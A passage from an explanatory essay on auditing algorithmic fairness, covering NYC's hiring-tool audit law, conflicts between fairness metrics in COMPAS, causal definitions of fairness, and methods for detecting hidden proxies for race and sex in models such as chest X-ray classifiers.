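An auditor could have followed New York City's rules and missed all of this. The city's Local Law 144, which took effect in practice in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless somebody has audited it for bias within the past year, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the law as the first of its kind in the country. The law firm Littler reports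 that the city's guidance lets a single audit cover several types of position. The guidance also lets a vendor give an auditor records from several employers, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's worked example appears to merge them all. An auditor who merged the pymetrics records in the same way would have published a ratio of 0.90. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators require a ratio for each position.

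Even separate ratios would miss repeated rejections of the same person, which appear only when researchers track applicants across employers. Of the people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, 4% got "do not recommend" from all ten, more than chance would predict. Some employers shared a model, so an applicant rejected by one had no real second chance at the other. These applicants may not belong to any protected group, in which case no comparison between groups would reveal the repeated rejections.

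### Which metric to calculate

Correcting a gap on one metric can open a gap on another. In the earlier hiring example where equalized odds holds, the classifier accepts 75% of the qualified people in each group (60 of 80 and 30 of 40) and nobody else. Suppose the employer moves the cut-offs until it accepts 45 people from each group. The second group has only 40 qualified people. If all 40 are accepted, that group's true positive rate rises to 100%, while the first group's falls to 45 of 80, or 56%. Closing the 30-percentage-point gap in selection rates has opened a 44-point gap in true positive rates.

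The dispute over COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending, involved a conflict of the same kind. ProPublica had compared error rates. Northpointe replied that the program satisfied predictive parity, which means that a "high-risk" label was right equally often for Black and white defendants. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be correct, using four quantities:

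- p is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labeled high-risk who do reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the program labels low-risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the program labels high-risk.

The program correctly labels p × (1 − FNR) of the group as high-risk. For each correct label it gives out (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong ones, and all the wrong ones go to the 1 − p of the group who do not reoffend. Therefore

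FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV, they cannot also have the same false positive and false negative rates, unless the predictions are perfect. In the Florida records that ProPublica collected, the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If a program had a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 30% for both groups, the formula would give a false positive rate of 49% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants.

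A developer could alter the program so that both error rates are 30% for everyone. A high-risk label would then be right for 71% of the Black defendants who received it but only 60% of the white defendants. White defendants could fairly complain that the label exaggerated their risk. Chouldechova found that COMPAS came close to predictive parity at every cut-off score of 4 or higher on its ten-point scale, but the error rates remained unequal at all of them.

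The base rates depend on the label. Obermeyer and colleagues note that recorded crime partly reflects how closely the police watch a group, so the true gap may be smaller than the gap between 51% and 39%. Fawkes and colleagues found that flawed data distorted predictive parity the most and demographic parity the least. Demographic parity is less affected because it hardly depends on labels.

### How practitioners make these choices

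Balayn and colleagues studied how people who build models handle such choices. They interviewed 30 practitioners, of whom 11 had used Fairlearn, 9 had used AI Fairness 360, and 10 had no practical experience of fairness methods. All 30 talked through a task in which a hospital wanted to predict which patients would return within 30 days. The 10 newcomers then had a tutorial on one of the toolkits and worked on a second medical task.

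The toolkits did some good. Newcomers rarely considered unfair outputs in the first task, but after the tutorial they discussed them and began to weigh metrics against each other. Experienced users said the toolkits saved time and gave them something to show colleagues who couldn't read code.

However, 12 of the 30 ran every available metric without asking what it meant, or declared a model satisfactory because it reached a certain value on a metric that they had often picked arbitrarily. Six of the 10 newcomers did this, as did 4 of the 9 people with moderate experience and 2 of the 11 with the most. One practitioner complained that for many companies fairness "is just a small checkbox". The toolkits had no visible effect on whether people considered harms that the metrics don't measure, for example by asking whether the hospital should use a model at all.

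Experience with a toolkit seemed to matter less than contact with other people. The ten practitioners who had discussed fairness with researchers or with colleagues from other disciplines all chose metrics to suit the case. Earlier interview studies, which Balayn and colleagues review, found that practitioners often redefined their task inappropriately to fit the tool, which can affect the choice of label.

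Thirty volunteers working on an exercise can't show how common these habits are in companies. A team working for a real hospital might take more care or have less time. Several participants said that their employers gave them no time to look for harms and set no requirements about them.

### The toolkit builders' reply

Toolkit developers can answer that these are all user errors. A user who enters the wrong groups, chooses a poor label or pools jobs that should be checked separately can correct the mistake and run the check again. The evidence partly supports this answer, since the critics found these biases by measuring named groups. Bommasani and colleagues needed only to apply the ordinary four-fifths rule to each position.

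The health-care program is an even better example for the builders. After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two groups then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They kept the rest of the program's design, needed no new statistical technique, and concluded that "label biases are fixable".

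But somebody first has to suspect the label. The manufacturer already had the records of those 3.7 million patients, but made the comparison only after outsiders had done so. Checklists can prompt the right question earlier. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) includes the question of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. Its example, the use of cost to predict need, was well known by then. A developer who uses the list will probably avoid that mistake, but may still make one that nobody has yet written down. Fairlearn has built-in warnings, but Balayn and colleagues observed that practitioners did not always heed them.

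The reply is weakest on metrics, because careful use cannot make an imperfect program satisfy both predictive parity and equal error rates when base rates differ between groups. A toolkit can calculate both and show the conflict, but people still have to decide which group should bear more of the mistakes.

Fawkes and colleagues offer sensitivity analysis as a partial remedy for doubtful data. The auditor describes a suspected flaw, states how large it might be, and calculates the range in which the metric's true value could lie. Suppose a classifier accepts exactly the 50 people with good reviews in each of two groups of 100, so that the gap in true positive rates appears to be zero. If supervisors may have marked down up to five good workers in either group, that group's rate could be as low as 50 ÷ 55, or 91%, and the gap as large as 9 points. For many metrics, they found that realistic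 flaws made the range so wide that the original result meant very little. The method shows how far to trust a finding of no bias, but the auditor still has to suspect the reviews and estimate how many are wrong.

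## The case that a correction must know what caused the gap

Some critics accept that a tool can measure a gap correctly, but object to closing the gap before anyone knows its cause. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, compare two gaps in American higher education. Asian students are better represented than white students, and white students are better represented than Black students. Both gaps violate demographic parity, so a tool that enforces equal selection rates would try to close both. But Black students are underrepresented because of a long history of discrimination. Asian students do well despite a long history of discrimination against them, and closing the gap between them and white students would mean admitting fewer of them.

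### One table, two causes

Suppose a warehouse wants a classifier to pick employees for promotion. It trains the classifier on the ratings that supervisors gave 200 past employees, 100 from each of two groups. The records also show who had taken a training course.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Took the course | 80 | 40 |
| Good ratings among those who took it | 60 (75%) | 30 (75%) |
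| Did not take the course | 20 | 60 |
| Good ratings among those who did not | 5 (25%) | 15 (25%) |
| All good ratings | 65 of 100 | 45 of 100 |

A classifier that reproduced these ratings would fail the four-fifths rule, since 45 ÷ 65 is 0.69.

Perhaps the course taught employees to do better work, and the supervisors rated everybody accurately. But the course ran only in the daytime, when most of the second group were asleep after a night shift.

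Or perhaps the course was worthless and both groups worked equally well. The supervisors had favourites, 80 in the first group and 40 in the second, and sent them on the course as a perk. They then gave good ratings to three-quarters of their favourites and a quarter of everyone else, regardless of how well they worked.

Both explanations fit every number in the table. If the course worked, the firm should also offer it at night. Raising the whole second group's scores instead would promote some people who hadn't learned the job, and would do nothing for the 20 people in the first group who also missed the course. If the supervisors showed favouritism, the firm should discard the ratings. But an auditor who compared only employees with the same training would find nothing wrong, because the two groups would have identical rates of good ratings.

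Chance can also produce a gap, especially between small groups. A significance test helps rule out chance (here z is 2.8, so chance is an unlikely explanation), but it can't show whether a useful course or favouritism caused the gap.

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues proved a general version of this point in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017). They call a fairness criterion observational if it depends only on the protected attribute, the other recorded features, the outcomes and the predictions. Demographic parity and equalized odds are observational. In general, no observational criterion can determine whether a protected attribute influences a prediction by a route that people consider unacceptable. The proof uses two different causal structures that can generate the same data. Statistics are still useful, because under some conditions data do rule out one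 explanation or the other.

The warehouse needs evidence that isn't in the table. It could count how many parcels each employee packed, or offer the course to randomly chosen workers and see whether their output rises.

### Causal definitions of fairness

Researchers who want to build causes into the definition of fairness usually start with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the one would change the other. If the course worked, the warehouse's graph is

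group → shift → course → rating

If the supervisors played favourites, it is

group → favouritism → course, and favouritism → rating

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed that a prediction is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. In symbols:

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

A is the protected attribute and X is the rest of the person's record. Ŷ(a′) is the prediction the person would have received if the attribute had been a′ instead of a. To calculate it, an analyst infers the person's unrecorded traits from the record, changes the attribute in the graph, and recalculates everything the attribute influences. A woman's counterfactual CV might therefore list different hobbies as well as a different sex.

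Kusner and colleagues illustrate the definition with car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Suppose each driver's liking for red equals their aggressiveness, plus 1 if they belong to this group. If two drivers each have an aggressiveness of 2, but only one belongs to the group, that driver scores 3 and the other scores 2. An insurer that sets prices by this score alone would charge the group member more because of a spurious correlation. If the insurer adds race to a simple linear model, the model can subtract the extra 1 and charge both the same. Leaving race out made the prices unfair in this example. Adding it works because the insurer has assumed, correctly here, that race affects the choice of car but not accidents.

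The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to use only variables that the protected attribute doesn't influence, even indirectly. That may leave very few variables, since race can affect schooling, income, address and test scores.

Path-specific fairness is less strict, because it lets the attribute influence a decision along some routes but not others. The question can be quite narrow. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (2022) gives the example of how listing male-associated hobbies on a CV affected whether an applicant was hired. At Berkeley, sex might have affected admission directly, through a biased committee, or indirectly, through the departments women applied to. Someone who considers the choice of department a legitimate reason for different admission rates would forbid only the direct route.

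The graph doesn't show whether a route is legitimate. If a department had put women off with hostile advertising, most people would count the route through department choice as discrimination too. The US Supreme Court considered a similar case in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where a company required a high school diploma for its better jobs. Race affected who had a diploma, which affected who got the job. The court ruled against the requirement because the work didn't justify it. In *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017), Nabi and Shpitser define discrimination as the presence of certain path-specific effects and call the choice of paths a "domain specific issue". They add that when the available data can't identify the effect along a path, removing that effect requires further assumptions.

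### A correction that rewards long hair

*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) shows what can go wrong with methods that use the protected attribute during training but hide it from the finished model. The paper calls these methods disparate learning processes. Reweighing and constrained training can both work this way.

The researchers simulated 2,000 job candidates, using 70% to train a classifier and the rest to test it. Past hiring depended on experience alone. Under their formula, a candidate with 9 years of experience had about a 5% chance of being hired, and one with 12 years had a 99% chance. Men averaged 11 years and women 5, so the employer had hired far more men. Women also tended to have longer hair, which played no part in hiring.

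An ordinary classifier trained on these records selected people by experience. The researchers then trained another with a published constraint method that reduces the correlation between sex and the model's predictions. This classifier's inputs included hair length but not sex. Giving extra credit for long hair raised women's scores on average, which reduced the correlation. The classifier hired women at about 105% of the rate for men, so it would easily pass an audit based on impact ratios.

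The individual decisions were much harder to defend. The constrained classifier rejected several women with 12 or more years of experience because they had short hair. It also hired several men with too little experience to have been hired before, because their hair was long. To see how this happens, imagine a rule that hires anyone for whom

years of experience + 0.3 × hair length in centimetres ≥ 14

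A woman with 12 years of experience and 5 cm of hair scores 13.5 and is rejected, while a man with 9 years of experience and 20 cm of hair scores 15 and gets the job.

This correction is mistaken because the training procedure turned hair length into a hiring criterion, although it was correlated with sex and had nothing to do with the work. The people it harmed included some of the best-qualified women, whom the constraint was supposed to help. The simulation also doesn't specify why the women had less experience. If earlier employers had refused to hire them, an employer might want to make allowances for that, but hair length would still be a bad way to decide who should benefit.

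### The admissions experiment

Lipton and colleagues admit that few firms would knowingly give a hiring model data on hair length, so they ran a second test on 11 years of records for about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science at a large American university. Faculty reviewers had marked each applicant as above or below the bar, and had admitted men and women at rates within one percentage point of each other. To create a bias to correct, the researchers changed the records of 25% of the admitted women to rejections.

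The other information in the records, such as country of origin and research interests, gave only weak clues to gender. A model trained to guess gender from it had an AUC of 0.59, which means that, given a random woman and a random man, it would rate the woman as more likely to be female 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The researchers trained an admissions classifier on half of the altered records, with and without the constraint, and compared the decisions on the other half. The constraint turned 43 acceptances into rejections. Five of these applicants were women, all with records that looked more typical of men. Most of the men who gained from the constraint had records that looked more typical of women. The ratio of women's admission rate to men's rose from 71.4% to 77.6%, still short of four-fifths.

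Five women is a small number, and the discrimination was artificial, but the researchers knew what a suitable correction would look like because they had created the bias themselves. They had taken admissions away from women regardless of field or country, whereas the constrained classifier gave admissions back partly according to field and country. Fazelpour and Lipton point out that this could benefit a woman who wants to study human-computer interaction, which already attracts more women, while penalising one who wants to study machine learning for choosing a field with few women. That penalty would give future applicants a reason to avoid machine learning. Language models present a related difficulty, since a probe trained to detect gender can also pick up features that matter to the task.

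Features that predict sex more accurately would not solve the problem. If the other features revealed everyone's sex exactly, a sufficiently flexible model could infer it and make decisions as though it had the hidden column. Lipton and colleagues argue that such a model should be no less legally suspect than one that uses sex openly. They also point out that these methods create a bad incentive, because developers can improve the results by adding features that predict sex, even if those features are unrelated to the ability to do the job.

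### Why separate cut-offs do at least as well

Lipton and colleagues also proved that if a developer wants particular selection rates, separate cut-offs for each group are at least as accurate as any method that hides the attribute from the model.

Suppose p is an applicant's true probability of being qualified, given everything on record, including group. Accepting the applicant is the correct decision with probability p, and rejecting them is correct with probability 1 − p. Accepting rather than rejecting therefore changes the expected number of correct decisions by

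p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

This number rises with p. Once the developer has fixed how many people to accept from each group, the most accurate choice is to accept those with the highest p in each, using a separate cut-off for each group. Any other rule with the same selection rates must accept someone with a lower p in place of someone from the same group with a higher p. Accepting a person with a p of 0.4 instead of one with a p of 0.7, for instance, reduces the number of correct decisions by 2 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.6 on average. Giving credit for hair length leads to this kind of swap.

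Separate cut-offs keep the order of applicants within each group, so no woman loses her place to a less qualified woman with longer hair. A developer can also require that every member of the disadvantaged group who would have been accepted before the correction is still accepted after it.

The practical advantage of separate cut-offs varied widely. In the admissions experiment, they raised the ratio to 78.3%, barely above the constraint method's 77.6% at the same accuracy. But the constraint method could raise it no further, while separate cut-offs could bring it to about 100% while lowering accuracy by less than one percentage point. Lipton and colleagues repeated the comparison on five public datasets. In a census dataset used to predict high incomes, the constraint lowered the ratio from 31% to 29%, while separate cut-offs raised it to 52.9% at the same accuracy. In a credit dataset,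 the constraint reduced both the ratio and the accuracy. The researchers attribute this to approximations in the particular method they tested, so another constraint method might do better.

The proof assumes the developer knows every applicant's true probability of being qualified, when in practice a model has to estimate it. It also measures accuracy against the labels, which the researchers had deliberately corrupted in the admissions experiment. Separate cut-offs are no better than other methods at identifying the causes of a gap.

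The main objection is the legal ban on separate cut-offs in American employment tests. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that New Haven had discriminated unlawfully by throwing out a firefighters' promotion exam because of the racial pattern in the results. The ruling pushes employers further towards methods that hide the attribute, though it does not forbid them to consider fairness while designing a test. Lipton and colleagues accept that disparate learning processes fit this ruling well. They reply that such methods meet the formal requirement without serving its purpose, because the finished model still favours people according to how male or female they seem. An employer may therefore find such a method harder to justify to applicants, even though it is easier to defend in court.

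### Objections to causal graphs

The critics' own path-specific methods have a serious weakness. They assume the causal graph is already known, but somebody has to draw it. The title of *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) sums up the difficulty. Kusner and colleagues concede that their definition requires strong assumptions. In the warehouse, two managers could each draw one of the two graphs, run the same software on the same records, and reach opposite conclusions about whether the ratings were fair.

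One reply is that a partial graph may be enough. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) works out the minimum assumptions that different questions require, and *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) extends the definition to cases where some of the arrows are uncertain. Another reply is that developers make causal assumptions even when they don't draw a graph. A developer who equalises selection rates, for example, is acting as though the gap had no legitimate cause. With a graph, colleagues can at least see what they would have to disprove. But I find no answer to the risk that a wrong graph with precise-looking numbers will persuade people more than it should.

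Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) argue in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* that enforcing these definitions can make everybody worse off, even when the graph is right. They imagine a college that wants its students to graduate and its student body to be diverse. For almost every possible population, if a policy satisfies counterfactual or path-specific fairness, there is another policy that everyone with those two aims would prefer. In their simulation of 100,000 applicants, both definitions forced the college to admit students by lottery, with the same chance for everyone regardless of test score or race.

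The reasoning behind the lottery is short. Take the applicant with the highest chance of admission, say 80%. The definition requires her chance to equal the average chance of all the people she might have been if her race had been different. Nobody's chance is above 80%, so that average can be 80% only if every one of those people has a chance of exactly 80%. If a different race could have led to any test score at all, those people include everyone in the other group. Applying the same argument from the other group back to hers gives everybody 80%. (If the college has fewer places, everybody's chance is lower, but it is still equal.)

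This result doesn't hold in every case. The college in the example knows only each applicant's race and test score. If changing someone's race would shift their score by a fixed number of points, the college could satisfy the definition by setting cut-offs for each race that many points apart. The broader objection also isn't limited to causal definitions, since Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary equalized odds. The objection is a strong argument against making a model obey a causal definition, but a much weaker one against using causal reasoning to find out why a gap exists before deciding what to do.

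### The dispute over race and sex as causes

Some philosophers and legal scholars reject the idea that race or sex can be one variable among others in a causal graph. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, says that the usual model, in which we imagine changing a person's race and leaving the rest alone, "is wrong". Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply the argument to fairness research.

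Hu and Kohler-Hausmann challenge modularity, the assumption that an analyst can change one arrow in a causal graph and leave the others as they were. In their first example, a graph shows being Catholic as a cause of attending Sunday Mass and believing in the resurrection. If modularity held, all Catholics could switch to Saturday services at a temple without changing what "Catholic" means. But these beliefs and practices are part of what makes someone Catholic, a kind of relation they call constitutive, so it makes little sense to treat them as separate effects.

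They think the same is true of sex. The usual graph of Berkeley admissions has an arrow from sex to choice of department. But they call math "a male-y thing" because the expectation that men do mathematics is part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman. An analyst who holds choice of department fixed to isolate the effect of sex therefore removes part of what is being studied. They compare sex with having attached earlobes. Rejecting applicants for their earlobes would be irrational and perhaps cruel, but it would be a different kind of wrong because earlobes have no social meaning. They argue that sex discrimination is especially serious because of the same connected expectations that the graph splits into separate arrows. They would prefer diagrams of what constitutes a social group, but they do not develop these into a test that an auditor could run. Hu argued in Phenomenal World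 in 2019 that the criticism also applies to path-specific methods, since they still start by switching a person's race at the top of the graph.

A common reply is to study the perception of race instead, which an experimenter can change. In a 2004 American experiment, researchers sent employers CVs with randomly assigned names, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Kilbertus and colleagues likewise recommend separating a protected attribute from proxies such as names, because people can intervene on a proxy. Researchers can easily test a classifier in the same way by changing the name on each CV and running the model again. This can show that the name affects the score, but not whether the classifier picks up race or sex from something else on the page. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann respond to the broader argument for studying perception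 in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024), which examines the common practice of equating the effect of perceived race with discrimination.

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, also find the appeal to perception inadequate. Replacing the name Jamal on a CV also changes the meaning of a degree from Howard University, a historically Black university, on the same CV. They propose describing the situation at two levels. In an example they borrow, a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson object both because it is crimson and because it is red. These explanations don't compete, and nobody can change an object from red to blue without also changing its shade. Similarly, they treat race as a high-level description of many lower-level facts, including names, schools and the way other people respond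 to them. On this view, changing race always means changing some of those facts, which they regard as harmless.

An analyst who uses this framework still has to decide which lower-level facts count as part of race. Analysts who decide differently can reach different verdicts about the same employer, but they can at least see where they disagree. American courts use a simpler test. In a 2020 sex discrimination ruling that Mossé and colleagues quote, the Supreme Court said to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". The philosophical dispute continues. Hu's *Racial difference and difference-making* (2026) describes a tension between defining race by social differences and treating it as a cause of them.

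Developers can make many decisions without isolating the effect of race. Whether a training course improves people's work, for example, is an ordinary causal question. Even when developers know what caused a gap, they may not know who should correct it. Fazelpour and Lipton point out that if unequal schooling produced a gap in hiring, developers can use a causal model to trace the gap to the schools, but not to determine how much of it the employer ought to correct.

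Investigations also take time, and applicants may miss out on jobs while an employer looks for the cause. Supporters of immediate correction can reasonably object to this delay, particularly where the law requires the employer to act whatever the cause. The employer could make a temporary correction, as long as someone is responsible for removing it once the cause is gone.

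## Can a hidden proxy be found and told apart from legitimate information?

A model can still use a proxy for a protected attribute after both the attribute and an obvious proxy have been deleted from the records. In *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) trained a model on roughly 48,000 census records to predict who had a high income, and treated marital status as the protected attribute. They left marital status out, but the model used relationship status as a strong proxy, since that column was essentially a more detailed version of the same information. When they deleted that column too and retrained the model, it used a new proxy that combined age (31 or younger), sex and capital losses (no more than $1,882.50). Deleting all three columns might have made the predictions worse.

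### Why checking one column at a time fails

The usual way to screen for proxies is to correlate each column with the protected attribute and remove those that are strongly correlated. This can miss a proxy formed by several columns together. Suppose a firm's records on 200 people contain two features that behave like coin tosses.

| First coin | Second coin | People | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 50 | First |
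| Heads | Tails | 50 | Second |
| Tails | Heads | 50 | Second |
| Tails | Tails | 50 | First |

Of the 100 people whose first coin shows heads, 50 belong to each group, and the same is true of the 100 with tails. The second coin splits the same way. Each coin therefore has a correlation of exactly zero with group membership and passes the screen. But the two coins match for everyone in the first group and for nobody in the second, so a classifier that accepts people whose coins match will accept the whole first group and reject the whole second group.

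A linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results, can't learn that rule from the two coins. But it can still combine columns into a proxy, and *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) points out that one of those columns may be unrelated to the protected attribute. Suppose half of each group lives on the near side of town, 20 minutes from work, and half on the far side, 40 minutes away. Everyone in the second group takes the bus, which adds 10 minutes. Side of town is unrelated to group, and commuting time is only loosely related to group, with a squared correlation of 0.2. But if the model subtracts the 20 or 40 minutes due to side of town from each person's commuting time, it gets 0 for everyone in the first group and 10 for everyone in the second.

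In real data, a combination of variables also tracked race more closely than any single variable did. Yeom's team trained a linear model to predict the violent crime rate in 1,994 American communities from 90 variables, none of which measured race directly. The single variable most closely tied to a community's racial make-up had a squared correlation of 0.73 with it, while a combination of 58 variables reached 0.85.

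### Predicting the attribute from everything at once

A stronger test is to train a second model to predict the protected attribute from all the features together, then try it on people who weren't in its training data. If it predicts well, the features contain the information in some combination. Researchers usually report the result as an AUC, from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). With the two coins, a decision tree (a model that uses a series of yes-or-no questions) could reach 1, but a linear model would stay at 0.5. A low AUC may therefore only mean that the auditor's model was too simple.

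In the best-known result from this test, models identified patients' race from X-rays, which radiologists had generally assumed nobody could do. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to predict self-reported race from three large collections of chest X-rays. They tested each model on new patients from the same collection and on the other collections. On the other collections, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99. Similar models reached 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

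The researchers then looked for an ordinary explanation. A model given only patients' body-mass index had an AUC of 0.55, and one given only their diagnoses reached 0.61 at best. Combining age, sex, disease and body build gave about 0.65. The information wasn't confined to one part of the image either, since the models usually did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole. They did better than chance even when the researchers shrank the images to 4 by 4 pixels.

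A standard check of the inputs would have found nothing. An X-ray has no "race" column to delete, doctors can't see race in it, and the average brightness of different tissues predicted race no better than chance (AUC 0.5). A hospital that recorded race could have compared a diagnostic model's error rates between groups, but a gap would not have shown whether the model was recognising race. Much simpler data may also reveal race. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from their vital signs alone.

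Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, found that models could recognise sex and age from heart ultrasound videos but were poor at recognising race. When white and non-white patients included the same share of men, the AUC for race was 0.57. It approached 0.84 as the researchers shifted the data towards all white patients being men and all non-white patients being women, because the model could recognise sex and use it as a clue to race. A high AUC for race may therefore partly reflect which patients are in the data. The X-ray result still stands, since Gichoya and colleagues tested such explanations on their own images and found them too weak.

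### Testing whether the decision uses the proxy

Even a perfect prediction of the attribute shows only that the information is present, not that a classifier uses it. Suppose two coin flips together reveal each person's group, but neither flip alone helps predict it. If a classifier accepts everyone with heads on the first coin and ignores the second, its decisions are unrelated to group.

Datta and colleagues therefore count a model's use of an intermediate calculation as proxy use only if the calculation is strongly associated with the protected attribute and its result affects the model's decisions. To measure the effect, they replace one person's result with that of a randomly chosen person and see how often the decision changes. If the classifier accepts people whose coins match, the calculation "do the coins match?" identifies the group perfectly, and swapping its result changes half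 the decisions. If the classifier looks only at the first coin, swapping also changes half the decisions, but the first coin alone has no association with group.

Their software examines each piece of a model and lists those that exceed a threshold on both measures. It needs access to the model's internal workings because comparing outcomes between groups can miss a proxy. In one of their examples, a retailer advertises baby products to customers whose purchases suggest that they are pregnant. To disguise this, it also sends the adverts to customers who aren't pregnant and never look at adverts. Pregnant and non-pregnant customers now receive adverts at the same rate, even though the retailer is still working out who is pregnant and acting on it. A companion paper, *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), applies the same definition to discrimination.

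Yeom and colleagues turn the two conditions into simple formulas for linear models. They define a component as any part of the model's sum, which may include all, some or none of each term.

association = (correlation between the component and the protected attribute)²

influence = variance of the component ÷ variance of the model's predictions

The 58-variable combination in the crime model had an influence of 0.34, so the model was using it. Another component had an association of 0.40 and an influence of 14.5, which means it varied 14.5 times as much as the predictions did. Other variables cancelled out most of that variation in the full model.

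The method does not always find a strong proxy. The Chicago police used a model to score people's risk of being involved in a shooting, based on eight inputs such as age and past arrests. Yeom's team couldn't obtain the model, so they built a linear copy from the records of 290,085 people. In the copy, no component whose association with race was above about 0.04 had an influence above 0.05. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the copy explained only about 80% of the variation in the real scores, and a linear method would miss a proxy like the two coins.

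Large neural networks are too complicated to check piece by piece, so researchers test them by experiment. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained 125 versions of a model to detect disease in chest X-rays and, as a second task, predict the patient's age. They trained five versions at each of 25 weights on the age task. A positive weight makes the model store more information about age, and a negative weight makes it discard some. For each version, they measured how accurately a probe could predict age from its activations and how much its error rates varied with patients' ages. If the versions that store more information about age are also less fair, the model is probably taking a shortcut, meaning it relies on a spurious correlation.

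The test was repeated on other data and other diseases, and with race instead of age. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that models that store more information about the attribute are always less fair.

| Task | Attribute | Correlation | Shortcut found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, original data | Age | 0.22 | Yes, weak |
| The same, with sick patients made 11.2 years older on average | Age | 0.67 | Yes, strong |
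| The same, with the age difference removed | Age | −0.12 | No |
| Enlarged heart | Race | 0.47 | Yes |
| Acne | Age | 0.18 | No |

The second and third rows show why a probe is not enough. Brown and colleagues selected models trained on each dataset that stored about the same amount of information on age, as measured by probes whose average error was 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance changed by 1.6% per decade of patient age in the models trained on the evened-out data, compared with 47% in those trained on the skewed data.

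The acne result is less clear than the table suggests. The models' performance differed by up to 53% per decade of patient age, and patients with acne were much younger than the rest, so a shortcut seemed likely. The correlation of 0.18 just missed statistical significance, while the 0.22 in the first row just reached it. With more models, both correlations might have been significant, or neither.

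Two later studies show how easy it is to blame a bias on the wrong cause. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that a leading chest X-ray model contained far more information about race than radiologists could read from the images. The model also missed disease more often in Black and female patients. These findings do not show that the information about race caused the missed diagnoses.

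Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested that kind of conclusion on 230,697 images from one American hospital. They took the activations of six image models, two of them trained on medical images, and subtracted the part that a linear formula could predict from a patient characteristic. Then they retrained a simple classifier to detect ten conditions, including pneumonia, and measured how much its AUC fell.

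| Characteristic | AUC for predicting it from the activations | Average fall in diagnostic AUC after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The classifiers hardly depended on race in this sense, yet their AUC still differed between racial groups by an average of 0.069. Kim's team link that gap to differences in how common each condition was in each group. Their main test removes only linear information, which is an important limit. A more flexible model could still predict race from the edited activations with an AUC of 0.91. A further test that removed some nonlinear information also showed that the classifiers depended much less on sex and race than on heart failure, though a small dependence on them remained.

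Brown's team did find a race shortcut for enlarged hearts, but both results may be right. Brown's team trained whole models on the task and examined one condition, while Kim and colleagues trained simple classifiers on top of finished models and averaged over ten conditions. A hospital would have to test the model it plans to use.

A search for hidden proxies should also avoid relying on a single detector. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) ran 12 shortcut detectors on artificial data that contained no shortcut, and three of them reported one every time. Requiring at least seven detectors to agree eliminated the false alarms. On one set of real chest X-rays, 5 of 13 detectors reported a shortcut involving race. Without the three unreliable detectors, only 2 of 10 did.

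### The Dutch student grants

Dutch students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant than those who live at home (€274.90 a month compared with €110.30 in higher education in 2024). Some students claimed the larger grant while living at home. From 2012 to June 2023, DUO, the agency that pays the grants, used a risk profile to decide which students to investigate. Amnesty International's November 2024 briefing, *Profiled Without Protection*, describes how the profile worked.

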